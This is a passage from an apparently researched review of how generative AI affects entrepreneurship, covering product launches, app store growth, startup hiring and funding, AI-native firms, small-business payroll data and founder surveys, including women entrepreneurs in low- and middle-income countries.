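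The study covers the first launches of 59,642 digital ventures between January 2020 and June 2025. It excludes podcasts, games, books, and companies whose websites were already more than six years old. The typical venture had one listed founder and launched about five months after its website appeared.

Cao and Bhatia matched each venture's main founder to a LinkedIn profile. About 16 percent of these founders had last worked in management and 28 percent in computing. About 10 percent had an advanced business degree, and 30 percent had a degree in engineering, information technology, mathematics or physics.

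The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they estimated its use in each of 85 product categories from the share of launches whose web address was on the site of a website builder such as Replit, Lovable or Framer (for example, an address ending in "replit.app"). They treated the 42 categories above the median as high-use, and compared how launches changed in high-use and low-use categories from the third quarter of 2022, just after GitHub Copilot went on general sale.

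This is a rough measure of AI use. Some of the builders were popular before they had any AI features. The shares also cover 2021 to 2025, so they partly reflect the boom itself, as Bena and colleagues' usage data do. Cao and Bhatia's count of launches leaves out most products that still had a builder's address, so the study misses some of the founders who relied most on these tools, many of whom probably can't program.

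### More launches, but no clear change in funding

The number of first launches in the two groups of categories moved in parallel until the end of 2022, then rose faster in the high-use group. Cao and Bhatia report a 42 percent difference, but this is a difference in natural logarithms (0.417), which converts to about 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 19 to 93 percent). The time from website to launch fell by about 16 percent (interval 3 to 27 percent), or nearly a month for a typical venture. Low-use categories also had more and faster launches after 2022, so these figures don't measure AI's whole effect.

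The average effect on a venture's chance of raising venture capital was 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +3 points. Only 7.7 percent of the ventures had raised any, so the results don't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

Founders' backgrounds made a clearer difference. The table converts the effects on launches from logarithms to percentages.

| Main founder's background | Extra launches by founders with it | Extra launches by founders without it | Effect on chance of venture capital, relative to founders without it |
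|---|---|---|---|
| Last job in management | 26% | 55% | −2.9 points |
| Advanced business degree | 22% | 51% | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Last job in computing | 54% | 46% | +1.4 points |
| Technical degree | 47% | 47% | +1.2 points |

The effect on launches was about twice as large for founders without a management background. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the method. The researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which makes growth look smaller in small groups. Suppose quarterly launches rise by half in both groups, from 2 to 3 for former managers and from 8 to 12 for other founders. After adding one, the increase appears to be 33 percent for former managers (from 3 to 4) and 44 percent for other founders (from 9 to 13). Former managers are a small group in every category, so the true gap is probably narrower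 than the one in the table.

A founder's technical background made no significant difference to launches. Cao and Bhatia find this surprising, since companies advertise AI app builders as a substitute for a technical co-founder. The tools may have let more non-programmers launch products while also helping programmers launch more.

AI raised the chance of funding by 1.4 percentage points more for founders from computing jobs than for other founders. Adding the estimate for other founders gives those from computing jobs a total gain of about 1.6 points, but the study doesn't test whether that total differs from zero.

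### The skill needed to start and the skill needed to grow

These findings are consistent if launching a product and building a company around it require different skills. To launch, a founder has to set a price, write a sales page and plan the marketing, and an LLM can do a passable job of each. Growing the company requires better software. Code that an AI wrote quickly is hard to maintain, and it may slow down when thousands of people use it or fail a customer's security checks. A founder who understands the code can use AI to fix these problems faster, while one who doesn't may be unable to tell whether a fix is any good.

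Suppose an engineer and a sales manager each want to sell scheduling software to dentists, and each can spend up to $15,000 on a launch. The engineer needs help with marketing, and the manager needs someone to build the product. Once they have a few thousand users, both have to rebuild the software, but the manager must first spend six months finding an engineer.

| | Engineer | Sales manager |
|---|---|---|
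| Cost of help to launch, without AI | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of help to launch, with AI | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Time to rebuild, without AI | 10 months | 16 months |
| Time to rebuild, with AI | 4 months | 10 months |

Without AI, only the manager can afford to launch. With AI, the engineer can too, so the extra launch comes from a founder with no management experience. AI also saves each of them six months on the rebuild. If investors will wait only eight months, that saving gets the engineer funded but makes no difference to the manager.

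AI can therefore make one skill less necessary for starting a company while making another more valuable for growing it. In the study, technical founders who had never been managers seem to have gained most. Bena and colleagues found a similar shift towards technical specialists among American startup founders.

The study supports this explanation only indirectly, because it has no data on code quality or on why investors chose a venture.

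### Other explanations for the results

After ChatGPT's release, thousands of people launched writing assistants, chatbots and image generators, partly because customers were curious about them. If many of these launches were in high-use categories, some of the 52 percent reflects demand for AI products rather than cheaper ways to build software. Cao and Bhatia don't separate the effect of this demand from that of cheaper development.

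The same boom could explain the funding result. Investors were eager to back AI companies after 2022, and they may have preferred founders with technical training whether or not those founders used AI to write code. The study's equation has no separate term for a change in technical founders' advantage across all categories. If investors began to favour technical founders in every category, the estimated effect of AI coding tools could include some of that change.

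Raising venture capital is also a narrow measure of success. *PHBench* reports that only 0.78 percent of launches featured on Product Hunt in 2023 led within 18 months to a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment. Cao and Bhatia's 7.7 percent is higher mainly because it includes smaller, earlier rounds and allows more time. A founder who earns $150,000 a year from a small scheduling app would count as unfunded but may never want an investor.

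Product Hunt launches also include weekend projects that never become businesses, because anyone can post a product there. The site's visitors are mostly technology enthusiasts, so the results are weak evidence about founders who sell to other customers, such as dentists, and no evidence about salons or food stalls.

### Solo founders and the daily top ten

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* examines what happened after the rise in entry, using a broader set of 160,143 Product Hunt launches. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. Solo founders gained most relative to teams in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology, which suggests that AI partly replaced co-founders.

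But solo founders didn't gain ground at the top. Product Hunt ranks each day's launches, mainly by users' votes and comments. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent after ChatGPT's release, and the gains went mostly to teams of more than three. Across all products, teams' share fell by two points. (That is a surprisingly small fall if solo launches grew so much faster, so the size of the solo boom is uncertain.)

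Teams may do better because they combine several people's skills, as the distinction between starting and growing a business would predict. They may also have more friends to vote for them. Only ten places are available each day, so a typical founder's chance of getting one has fallen as the number of launches has grown.

The share of solo launches with no update posted on the site within a year rose from 95.1 percent before ChatGPT to 97 percent after it. This is weak evidence that more founders gave up, because updates were already rare and a founder can improve a product without announcing it on the site.

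The products became slightly more unusual, judging by how rare their combinations of category tags were, and the change was larger for solo founders. Cheng and Gao found the opposite in their Product Hunt data. A new combination of tags, such as "AI" with "gardening", doesn't necessarily mean an original product.

### More apps, but not more users

App stores provide newer data, collected after AI agents began to write whole programs. According to *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, about 600,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024. Another 560,000 appeared in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. Total downloads grew by only 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026.

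These counts are estimates from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, and MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that the firm extrapolates from incomplete data. Figures from Appfigures, a rival firm, are lower but also show growth. Its report *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 557,000 new apps in 2025, up from 448,000 in 2024. It credits AI coding tools but also TikTok, where little-known apps had found millions of users. For the first quarter of 2026, Sensor Tower estimates a rise of 84 percent (Tilley, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*), while Appfigures estimates 60 percent (MacStories, *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*).

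The number of new apps can surge without AI. Sensor Tower counted about 890,000 in 2016, before large language models were widely available. That is still the record, though 2026 is on course to pass it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best evidence on whether new apps find users. They tracked each month's new apps in several stores and added up these apps' use in their first three months.

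| Store | New apps a month before the rise | New apps a month in 2026 | Total early use of new apps | Share of new apps with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | about 100,000 | Flat | Up from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 | about 60,000 | Flat | Up slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 | about 13,000 | Falling, as before | Up from 18% to 31% |

"Almost no users" means fewer than ten ratings on Apple's App Store, fewer than about 100 downloads on Google Play, or fewer than ten downloads on the Chrome Web Store. The Apple figure is the least reliable because many people use an app without rating it.

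Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps don't reach users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got at least ten ratings fell by a third, from 21 to 14 percent. But the number of new apps probably rose by more than half, and if it did, more apps than before found at least a small audience. Since total use was flat, the average new app was used less.

The data don't show whether the new apps are worse or whether people just don't find them. A founder with a poor app needs to test and improve it, while one with a good app that nobody has heard of needs marketing. The data also cover little more than a year of agents, and some apps take longer than three months to catch on.

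Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a mobile app before he used AI to build two. The first, a news reader, took about seven weeks and had earned about $500 when The Star described it in July 2026. The second, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week, reached 20,000 downloads and earned $3,000. Together the apps earned about $440 for each week of work, which is poor pay for an engineer, although they may go on earning. The second app also shows why quick launches can be useful, since Pérez was able to try again after a modest result on the first.

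### Whether technical skill still matters as much

Cao and Bhatia's data end in June 2025, a few months after Claude Code's release, so their funding result mostly describes founders who used autocomplete, chatbots and early app builders. Agents can now find and fix many of the faults that once required an engineer, so a non-technical founder may get further before needing one. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of technical and non-technical founders with the tools of 2026.

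The closest newer evidence covers people who already program. Demirer and colleagues also followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using autocomplete and two kinds of agent together raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, but raised the number of projects by only 50 percent and the number of finished releases by only 30 percent. Some of the increase may have occurred because developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, also saved 23 percent more changes in the long run.

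The drop from 180 to 30 percent suggests that reviewing, testing and releasing software still take a lot of human work, which favours founders who can do this work themselves. But the gains in saved code changes were larger for developers who had been less active on GitHub, which could mean that agents help less practised programmers catch up. Developers can also be inactive there for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a job where all the code is private.

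Each new generation of tools also took over more of the later steps. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents could also prepare whole sets of changes for review. If this continues, the technical skill needed to grow a software company could become as easy to replace as the managerial skill needed to start one. Founders would have less need to understand code, but they would still have to find users, which already appears to be the harder part, judging by app store data.

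## Data on hiring, output and funding in startups

Launch sites and app stores show what founders release, but not how many people they employ or how much they sell. Gupta and colleagues studied both in 94,789 American startups founded from 2018 to 2021, which they followed until 2025. They took the startups from Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of companies that might raise venture capital, and identified each startup's employees from LinkedIn profiles.

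All of these startups existed before ChatGPT, so most of the results describe how young companies changed, not what kind of company people now start. The researchers calculated each startup's exposure from the jobs its staff held in September to November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They compared changes at more and less exposed startups, controlling for anything that affected a whole state or any of 686 industry categories in a given quarter.

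### A small fall in employment

After ChatGPT's release, a fully exposed startup cut employment by about 8 percent relative to one with no exposure. At the average exposure of 31 percent given in the paper's text, the fall is

$$0.31 \times 8\% \approx 2.5\%$$

For a startup with 11 employees, that is about a quarter of one job. One of the paper's tables gives an average exposure of 39 percent and a median of 41 percent, which would make the fall about 3 percent. When Gupta and colleagues split the startups at the median exposure, the more exposed half shrank by only 0.6 percent relative to the other half, and that difference could be due to chance (p < 0.1).

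The fall began within three months of ChatGPT's release and grew until the data ended in August 2025. The early start raises some doubt that AI was the cause, because few startups could have reorganised around GPT-3.5 by February 2023. Higher interest rates were squeezing startups at the time, and a founder who needs to save money might let a junior marketer go before an engineer, with or without AI.

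But a funding squeeze doesn't fully explain the fall. The estimate was about the same when the researchers excluded startups that had already raised venture capital, and exposed startups later raised more money. Remote work doesn't explain the fall either, although it might explain Gallacher's results on business applications. The fall was still about 5 percent for a fully exposed startup after the researchers accounted for remote work, offshoring and the share of technology jobs.

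The change in employment also depended on which tasks were exposed. Employment fell by about 14 percent where all the exposed tasks were core ones, the main duties of a job. It rose by about 19 percent where they were all supplementary, though this estimate is much less certain. Writing is a core task for a copywriter, while note-taking is probably a supplementary one for a therapist, who can see more clients if notes take less time.

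### Who left, and what happened to them

Exposed startups kept hiring at about the same rate, but more people left. Before ChatGPT, 5.75 percent of a startup's staff left in an average quarter. Full exposure raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, or about 24 percent.

Those who left were mostly junior staff and people who did hands-on work such as coding, design or data analysis. At a fully exposed startup, the share of staff at manager level or above rose by 1.8 points, from about 59 percent. (Startups are generous with titles, which is how more than half the employees of an 11-person company can be senior.)

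Nearly half of the additional departures led to at least six months without a new job. More people moved to jobs with lower pay and less exposure to AI, while the number who moved to better-paid jobs didn't clearly change. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the additional leavers were pushed out. That is plausible, though LinkedIn profiles don't record why somebody left. The salaries are also estimates based on role, seniority, company and location. Someone who freelances without updating their profile would look unemployed.

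The additional workers who left were no more likely to start their own firms. This is further evidence that lost jobs don't explain much of the rise in new firms, at least among startup workers.

Some of the founders' gain therefore came at the expense of junior staff. At average exposure, the estimated fall in payroll is a little under 3 percent, which would save a typical startup just under $40,000 a year.

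### Why founders who can code cut most

| Founder's background | Fall in employment, fully exposed startup | Approximate fall at 31% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science degree | 19% | 6% |
| No computer science degree | 5% | 2% |
| Has worked in a computing job | 14% | 4% |
| Has not worked in a computing job | 3% | 1% |

Founders who had started a company before or had already raised venture capital did not cut significantly more than founders who hadn't. Gupta and colleagues infer that technical skill, more than business experience or pressure from investors, determined how quickly startups put AI to use. A founder who can program knows which of a junior developer's tasks an AI can do and can check the result. Without that skill, a founder who lets the developer go has nobody to catch errors in the AI's code.

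Another possibility is that technical founders employed people in different jobs. If their exposed staff were mostly developers and other founders' exposed staff were mostly salespeople, AI may have replaced more of the developers' work. The researchers also don't break down sales or funding by the founder's background, so their results can't show whether technical founders made more money after cutting staff.

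Asam and Heller argue in *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024) that a tool anyone can buy can still give technical founders an advantage if it complements skills they already have. They use the release of GitHub Copilot as a natural experiment and measure startups' productivity by their funding. Their argument partly answers Barney and Reeves's case against AI as a lasting advantage, because the advantage here depends on the founder's skill, which is scarce. But the first Copilot probably favoured technical founders more than the agents of 2026 do.

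### More code, more sales and more funding

The next table gives Gupta and colleagues' results for output and funding. The percentages for sales and venture capital rounds are relative changes in probability. For example, a 25 percent rise in the chance of having sales in the top fifth means a rise from 17.7 to about 22 percent.

| Outcome | Fully exposed startup | At 31% exposure | Strength of evidence |
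|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub contributions | +64% | +17% | p < 0.1 |
| GitHub contributions per contributor | +75% | +19% | p < 0.05 |
| Chance of sales in the top fifth | +25% | +8% | p < 0.01 |
| Chance of sales per employee in the top fifth | +20% | +6% | p < 0.05 |
| Chance of a venture capital round | +21% | +6% | p < 0.01 |
| Chance of a late-stage round | +59% | +18% | p < 0.01 |
| Total money raised | +50% | +13% | p < 0.1 |

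GitHub contributions measure activity in a startup's code, such as changes that programmers save. The 64 percent figure is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 percent fewer contributions to almost three times as many. Only a fifth of the startups had GitHub data.

Even a precise count of code changes would be a weak measure of productivity once AI writes code. Suppose a programmer saves 20 changes a month and finishes one feature. With AI she saves 33, about 64 percent more, but 13 of them repair faults in code the AI wrote, so customers still get one feature. An AI agent can also inflate the count by splitting one job into dozens of small changes.

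*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, a 2025 paper on the 2021 trial version of Copilot, attributes the decrease to extra maintenance. That version ran on a model built from GPT-3, so the problem may be smaller now. But Demirer and colleagues, whose data include agents, found that most of the additional code didn't become finished releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if AI effort becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only 2.5 percent more of it relative to their own, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

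Sales are a better measure because a customer has to pay. The paper's introduction describes the result as a 20 percent higher likelihood of "top-quartile" sales, but its tables use the top fifth. The measure shows only whether a startup passed a threshold, so one that barely crossed it counts the same as one that multiplied its sales by ten. The median startup in the data had no recorded sales, so the result mostly concerns the minority that were already selling or soon would be. Sales data were available for 45 percent of the startups.

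The rise in the chance of raising any venture capital round is fairly solid, but the 59 percent rise in late-stage rounds is not. That estimate was only 14 percent, and not statistically significant, before Gupta and colleagues allowed for different trends among startups of different initial size and growth. Late-stage rounds were also very rare before ChatGPT, at about half a percent, so a 59 percent rise adds only about a third of a percentage point.

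Funding also reflects what investors expect, and exposed startups may have been better placed to present themselves as AI companies during the boom. The researchers repeated their employment analysis without startups that mention generative AI in their descriptions and still found that employment fell by about 6 percent. They didn't run the same check on funding.

### Smaller first investments in more startups

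Employment growth used to help startups raise money because investors took it as a sign of momentum, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. If a startup can now grow without hiring, investors need other signs of momentum, and the startup may need less money from them.

Gupta and colleagues studied 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. They compared venture capital firms that had invested in markets more exposed to LLMs with firms that had invested in less exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed firms made 12 percent smaller first investments, and 7 percent more of them, than they otherwise would have. The total they invested didn't clearly change.

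Before ChatGPT, the average first investment was about $7.9 million, so a 12 percent fall takes it to about $7 million. If AI has cut a founder's costs by at least 12 percent, she can get just as far with the smaller sum and may be able to keep more of the company. In *Mapping AI into Production*, founders who learned where to use AI also expected to need less capital. But if her costs haven't fallen, her money will run out sooner. The clearest gains go to founders who would otherwise not have got a first investment.

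Cloud computing also made first rounds smaller and more numerous, but AI keeps cutting costs after launch, which could help more of these startups survive to a second round. First rounds in software may also have grown unusually large during the 2021 boom and then returned to normal, in which case AI would account for only part of the fall in their size.

In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, Impink and Wright compared similar software startups and found that those using generative AI to develop products raised 15 percent less funding. The gap was larger in competitive markets where many similar startups had adopted AI. Startups that aimed at a broad market and adopted AI within six months of its release raised 30 percent more.

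These results can fit with those of Gupta and colleagues, who measured how much of a startup's work AI could do, not whether the startup used AI to develop products. Investors might like that a startup saves money by using AI for bookkeeping and customer emails but dislike that its AI-built product looks the same as many others. The gain for early adopters also suggests that some of the advantage came from moving first and won't be available to founders who copy them.

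### More startups, about the same number of jobs

To see whether new startups made up for the jobs lost at older ones, Gupta and colleagues compared 8,665 markets, each a combination of one industry and one state. In markets with above-median exposure, relative to the rest:

- The number of new startups rose by 6 percent, and employment at startups less than a year old rose by about 5 percent.
- The average new startup was 6 or 7 percent smaller, and the average existing one about 5 percent smaller.
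- Total startup employment fell by about half a percent, which is indistinguishable from no change.
- The share of senior staff rose by about half a percentage point.

New startups can offset the losses only because the losses are small. In an average market, startups employed about 65 people, of whom only five worked at startups less than a year old. A 5 percent rise in employment at these new startups adds about 0.3 jobs. If the other 60 jobs fell by 0.6 percent, the difference between more and less exposed startups in the earlier comparison, the market would lose about 0.3 jobs. A 5 percent fall in those 60 jobs would eliminate three jobs, far more than the new startups would add. The 5 percent fall in average size doesn't imply a loss that large, because the calculation gives a market with three startups the same weight as one with three hundred.

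Some people are worse off even when the total number of jobs stays the same. A junior designer who loses a job gains little when a new startup hires a senior engineer three months later.

Bena and colleagues, by contrast, found that employment rose by 7.4 percent in exposed industries, but they counted only firms less than two years old. The closest figure from Gupta and colleagues is a rise of about 5 percent at new startups, so the two studies mostly agree about new firms. Gupta and colleagues found a total change of about zero because they also counted older startups, which were shrinking.

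The populations also differ, because Bena and colleagues' figure includes young firms that will never seek an investor. Bena and colleagues measured exposure by how people actually use Claude, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured it by what AI could do in each occupation. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of such data, Babina (2026) warns that measures of AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

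### Startups built around AI

The founder of a startup launched after ChatGPT can plan for a small team from the start instead of cutting existing staff. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning study such companies using data on 2,891 startups that took part in Y Combinator, an American accelerator, between 2020 and 2024. They classify the 990 startups that labelled themselves AI companies as AI-native.

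The AI-native startups had about 13 employees on average and the others had 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. That gap is very misleading, because AI startups tend to be younger. In an invented example, every startup from 2020 has 60 employees and every startup from 2024 has eight, whether or not it uses AI:

| | Startups from 2020 | Startups from 2024 | Average employees |
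|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native | 10 | 90 | 13 |
| Other | 65 | 35 | 42 |

The averages match the real ones, even though AI makes no difference to any startup in the table. A similar error would arise if AI-native startups were mostly software companies and the others included manufacturers, which need more people for reasons unrelated to AI.

Kim and Koning therefore compared startups from the same industry and period, which reduced the gap from about 70 percent to 25 percent. In a larger sample of venture-backed startups from PitchBook, the gap was 12 percent. Buteau notes in *The rise of the AI native firm* that the Y Combinator gap lasted for at least three years after the programme, so AI-native startups don't seem to have merely delayed their hiring.

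The 25 percent gap is much better evidence that these companies need fewer people, but it doesn't prove that AI is the reason. Founders who choose to build AI products may also prefer small teams, and some may have adopted the AI label for marketing. Kim and Koning acknowledge that their results are correlations.

AI-native startups also had a 13 percent greater share of engineers, while their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. They had about a 20 percent higher share of senior employees, and their staff were more likely to have advanced degrees and to come from prestigious employers, according to Fortune (2026). An engineer with a good network can recruit such people more easily than a first-time founder in a small town can.

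Kim and Koning think the teams are smaller mainly because AI does work inside the product. A design agency needs more designers as it gets more clients, even if each designer uses AI. Gamma's customers make their own presentations with its software, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. The pattern was strongest in services such as tutoring and customer support, where AI-native startups had about 70 percent fewer employees than comparable ones.

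Startups whose job advertisements mentioned tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot were no smaller than other startups once the researchers controlled for other differences. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that employment fell even at startups without AI products. But job advertisements are a poor guide to who uses AI, since by 2024 many startups used these tools without mentioning them. An effect of 2 or 3 percent would also be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

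*AI-Native Firms* reports that investors valued the two kinds of startup about equally, which implies more value per employee. In the PitchBook sample, value per employee was 76 percent higher. A 12 percent smaller team would by itself raise that figure by only about 14 percent, so most of the difference probably comes from higher valuations. Valuations depend on expectations of future profits and could fall if investors lose enthusiasm for AI.

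### First-year headcount at ordinary small firms

Payroll records cover many businesses that venture capital databases miss. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) compares firms founded in 2023 with firms founded in 2024, using records from Gusto, a payroll company with more than 500,000 small and medium-sized customers. It counts employees when each firm was 12 months old, so the newer firms don't look smaller just because they have had less time to hire.

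In information and professional services, where AI can do much of the work, firms founded in 2024 had about 6 percent fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. The gap was about 16 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and 10 percent in other technology hubs. Average size did not change meaningfully outside the hubs or in other industries.

Bowen argues that interest rates can't explain the fall, because they began to decline in late 2024, which should have made hiring easier. But two years of founders is limited evidence, and the average can fall without any firm needing fewer people. Suppose 100 firms with five employees each open every year, and AI then allows 11 more people to open firms with two employees each. The average falls by 6 percent, although the original 100 firms hire exactly as before. Bowen notes that business applications rose in late 2024, so some of the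 fall could have happened this way.

Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026) compares 1,593 existing small businesses that used generative AI with 669 that knew about it but hadn't adopted it. A year after adoption, the users had about 7 percent more employees than comparable non-users. The gain was about 10 percent among firms with fewer than ten employees, but firms with 10 to 24 had no measurable gain. Very small health care and education businesses grew most, by 19 percent, and hired people such as dental hygienists and therapists.

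AI can lead some firms to cut staff and others to hire. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a firm's workforce shrinks when output per worker grows faster than sales. A new software company with a few customers may need one developer instead of two. A dentist with a waiting list can use the hours AI saves on paperwork to see more patients, and then needs another hygienist.

The hiring result could also reflect existing plans to expand, since an owner with such plans has more reason to try AI and would have hired anyway. The two groups had similar employment trends before adoption, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because past payroll data wouldn't show plans for future hiring. If AI did cause the growth, the smallest firms gained most, which would favour owners who can't afford an office manager.

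Revenue also rises with exposure to AI, but this result is harder to interpret. Gusto's *The Reality of AI’s Impact on Small Businesses* tracked about 7,700 firms and found that when a firm's exposure rose by 10 percentage points, its monthly revenue was about 2.2 percent higher six months later. For a typical firm, that is about $53,800 a year. But a firm's exposure rises when it hires a marketer or a bookkeeper, since AI can help with much of their work, and the marketer may have raised revenue without using AI. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by holding exposure at its level before ChatGPT's release.

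In the same payroll data, employment at these small businesses grew by 9.6 percent overall between January 2023 and November 2025, but by only 3.4 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI, where the number of workers aged 22 to 28 fell. In Gusto's *2026 New Business Formation* (2026), however, owners who didn't plan to add staff cited AI less often than uncertain demand or productivity improvements unrelated to AI.

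## Surveys of founders and records of payments

Payroll records and startup databases rarely show whether a founder uses AI, so researchers usually infer it from job titles or industries. In a survey, they can ask founders directly. Gusto surveyed 1,051 Americans who started a business in 2025 and found that 60 percent had used AI to help launch it, twice the rate of two years earlier. Of those who did, 75 percent used it to develop business ideas, 53 percent for administrative or legal tasks, and 51 percent to set up their operations. Younger owners were more likely to use it, with a rate of 71 percent in Generation Z and 42 percent among Baby Boomers.

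Half of the owners thought AI had made starting the business much faster or cheaper, but only 3 percent thought they probably wouldn't have started without it. If they are right, AI added about three new businesses for every 97 that would have existed anyway. Bena and colleagues' estimate for exposed industries is over 20 percent, though it comes from comparing groups of industries and isn't a national total. Owners may also misjudge what they would have done. Someone who has wanted to open a bakery for years may feel certain she would have opened it anyway, even if saving $3,000 on a website and legal forms finally persuaded her.

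### Why official surveys find lower rates

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20 percent among those with four or fewer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the bureau's survey with others, including one that asks individuals about their use of generative AI at work.

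| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusto | Owners who started in 2025 | Help with launching the business | 60% |
| Gusto | Owners who started in 2025 | Use in regular operations | 44% |
| Allen | Individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | about 41% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms with employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |

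An owner who used ChatGPT once, to draft a business plan in March, counts towards Gusto's 60 percent but wouldn't count in a Census survey in October. The 44 percent figure is a fairer comparison. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answered. The Census sample includes plumbing firms that have worked the same way for 30 years, while Gusto's owners were all starting new businesses. They may also have been unusually ambitious, since 13 percent had money from venture capital funds or from angels, wealthy people who invest their own money.

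Poleg, who charts the Census survey's results, points out that it covers only businesses with employees. It leaves out the nearly 30 million American businesses that have none, a Census count cited by Fortune (2026). Most of the founders behind the recent boom in business applications probably have no employees, so the survey's rate of AI use is a poor guide to theirs.

A change in the Census Bureau's question also makes AI use seem to have grown faster than it did. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which could exclude an owner who used it only for emails. About 9 percent of firms were using AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The new question covers any business function, so part of the jump to 17 percent by December came from counting more kinds of use. But some of the growth was real, since the rate under the old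 wording rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen.

Since the change, use has grown among firms with at least 20 employees but not clearly among smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms, which were larger than average, employed 32 percent of workers. Small firms that don't use AI aren't necessarily missing out, since some, such as a two-person cleaning business, have less paperwork for it to do.

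### Women entrepreneurs in 66 countries

A survey for the Cherie Blair Foundation for Women, a charity, found a much higher rate. Malik, Naz and colleagues (2026) report in *Adopted not embedded* that, of 3,072 women business owners in low- and middle-income countries, 82 percent used AI in their businesses and 45 percent used it every day.

The researchers recruited these women online in late 2025, through partner organisations, social media, contacts from earlier surveys and a research company. They received 7,470 submissions and discarded about 800 as fake or invalid, including a large batch from one automated attack. They then kept only complete answers from women who owned at least 51 percent of a business. The survey reached 66 countries, but ten supplied 91 percent of the answers, led by Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than 70 percent of the women had a university degree. Malik and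 colleagues warn that the sample doesn't represent women entrepreneurs in general. A market trader without internet access, for example, could not have taken part.

In the foundation's survey a year earlier, 38 percent of the women used AI. Different women answered that survey, and the research company began helping in 2025, so part of the increase may come from a change in who took part.

The women reported these benefits from AI, according to the Cherie Blair Foundation for Women's *Adopted not embedded* summary and the full report:

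| Benefit | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Saved time | 69% |
| Innovation through new capabilities | 42% |
| Better customer engagement | 35% |
| More sales | 34% |
| Lower costs | 18% |

Expanding into new markets was also much less common than saving time. In a separate question about their business as a whole, 22 percent of the women said they had expanded into new markets in 2025, but some of them may have done so without help from AI.

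In the same survey, the share of women who named higher sales as one of their successes fell from 58 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025, while AI use more than doubled. The samples and economic conditions differed between the two years, so these figures don't show that AI reduced sales. They do show that the adoption rate is a poor measure of how businesses are doing.

Most of the women used AI for marketing, learning and design. Only 35 percent used it for bookkeeping and 30 percent for operations. Among those who used it for bookkeeping, finance or operations, 45 percent reported higher sales or revenue, compared with 25 percent of other users. The foundation recommends helping more women use AI in these areas. That could be good advice, but businesses with enough sales to need proper accounts may already have been growing. Intuit, which sells accounting software, was a partner in the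 research.

In the survey, AI use was higher among women with more education and in larger firms. Among women whose education ended at secondary school, 62 percent used AI, compared with 85 percent of those with a bachelor's degree and 91 percent of those with a higher degree. (The text of the full report gives 99 percent for graduates, but its chart shows that this figure includes women who only planned to use AI.) About 35 percent of women working alone used AI daily, half the rate in the largest firms. Among women working alone, 24 percent paid for an AI tool, compared with more than 60 percent of firms with 11 to 29 employees.

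Cost is still an obstacle for some, even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Of the women who already used AI, 46 percent named high costs as a barrier to using it better, and 43 percent named a lack of skills. Non-users most often named a lack of skills. A quarter of users also lacked a reliable connection or device, a problem that cheaper models don't solve.

### Gender gaps in use

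The foundation surveyed only women, so its results can't show whether men use AI more. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies of about 100,000 people in 26 countries. In 15 of the 16 studies, women were less likely than men to use generative AI, according to Charter, a publication about work. The exception was a study of technology workers.

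Malik and colleagues cite a later count from the same research, covering more than 140,000 people, in which women's odds of using AI were 22 percent lower than men's. Odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, so if 50 percent of men use AI, this gap means that about 44 percent of women do.

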